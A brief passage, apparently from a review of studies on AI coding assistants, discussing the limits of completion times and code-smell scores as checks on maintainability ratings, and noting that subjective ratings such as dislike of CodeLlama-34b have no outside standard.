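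The newcomers' times would make a good check on ratings of maintainability, because the newcomers had no part in deciding when the original code was finished. But the times are an incomplete measure, because developers differ greatly in speed and code that is easy to extend with one feature may be hard to extend with another. One developer's time is therefore a poor guide to how maintainable a program is. Borg and colleagues also scored the code with software that detects more than 25 kinds of code smell, and found no significant difference in those scores either.

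Some ratings have no outside standard because they are meant to measure the person's opinion. For example, completion times can't show that the programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment were wrong to dislike CodeLlama-34b.
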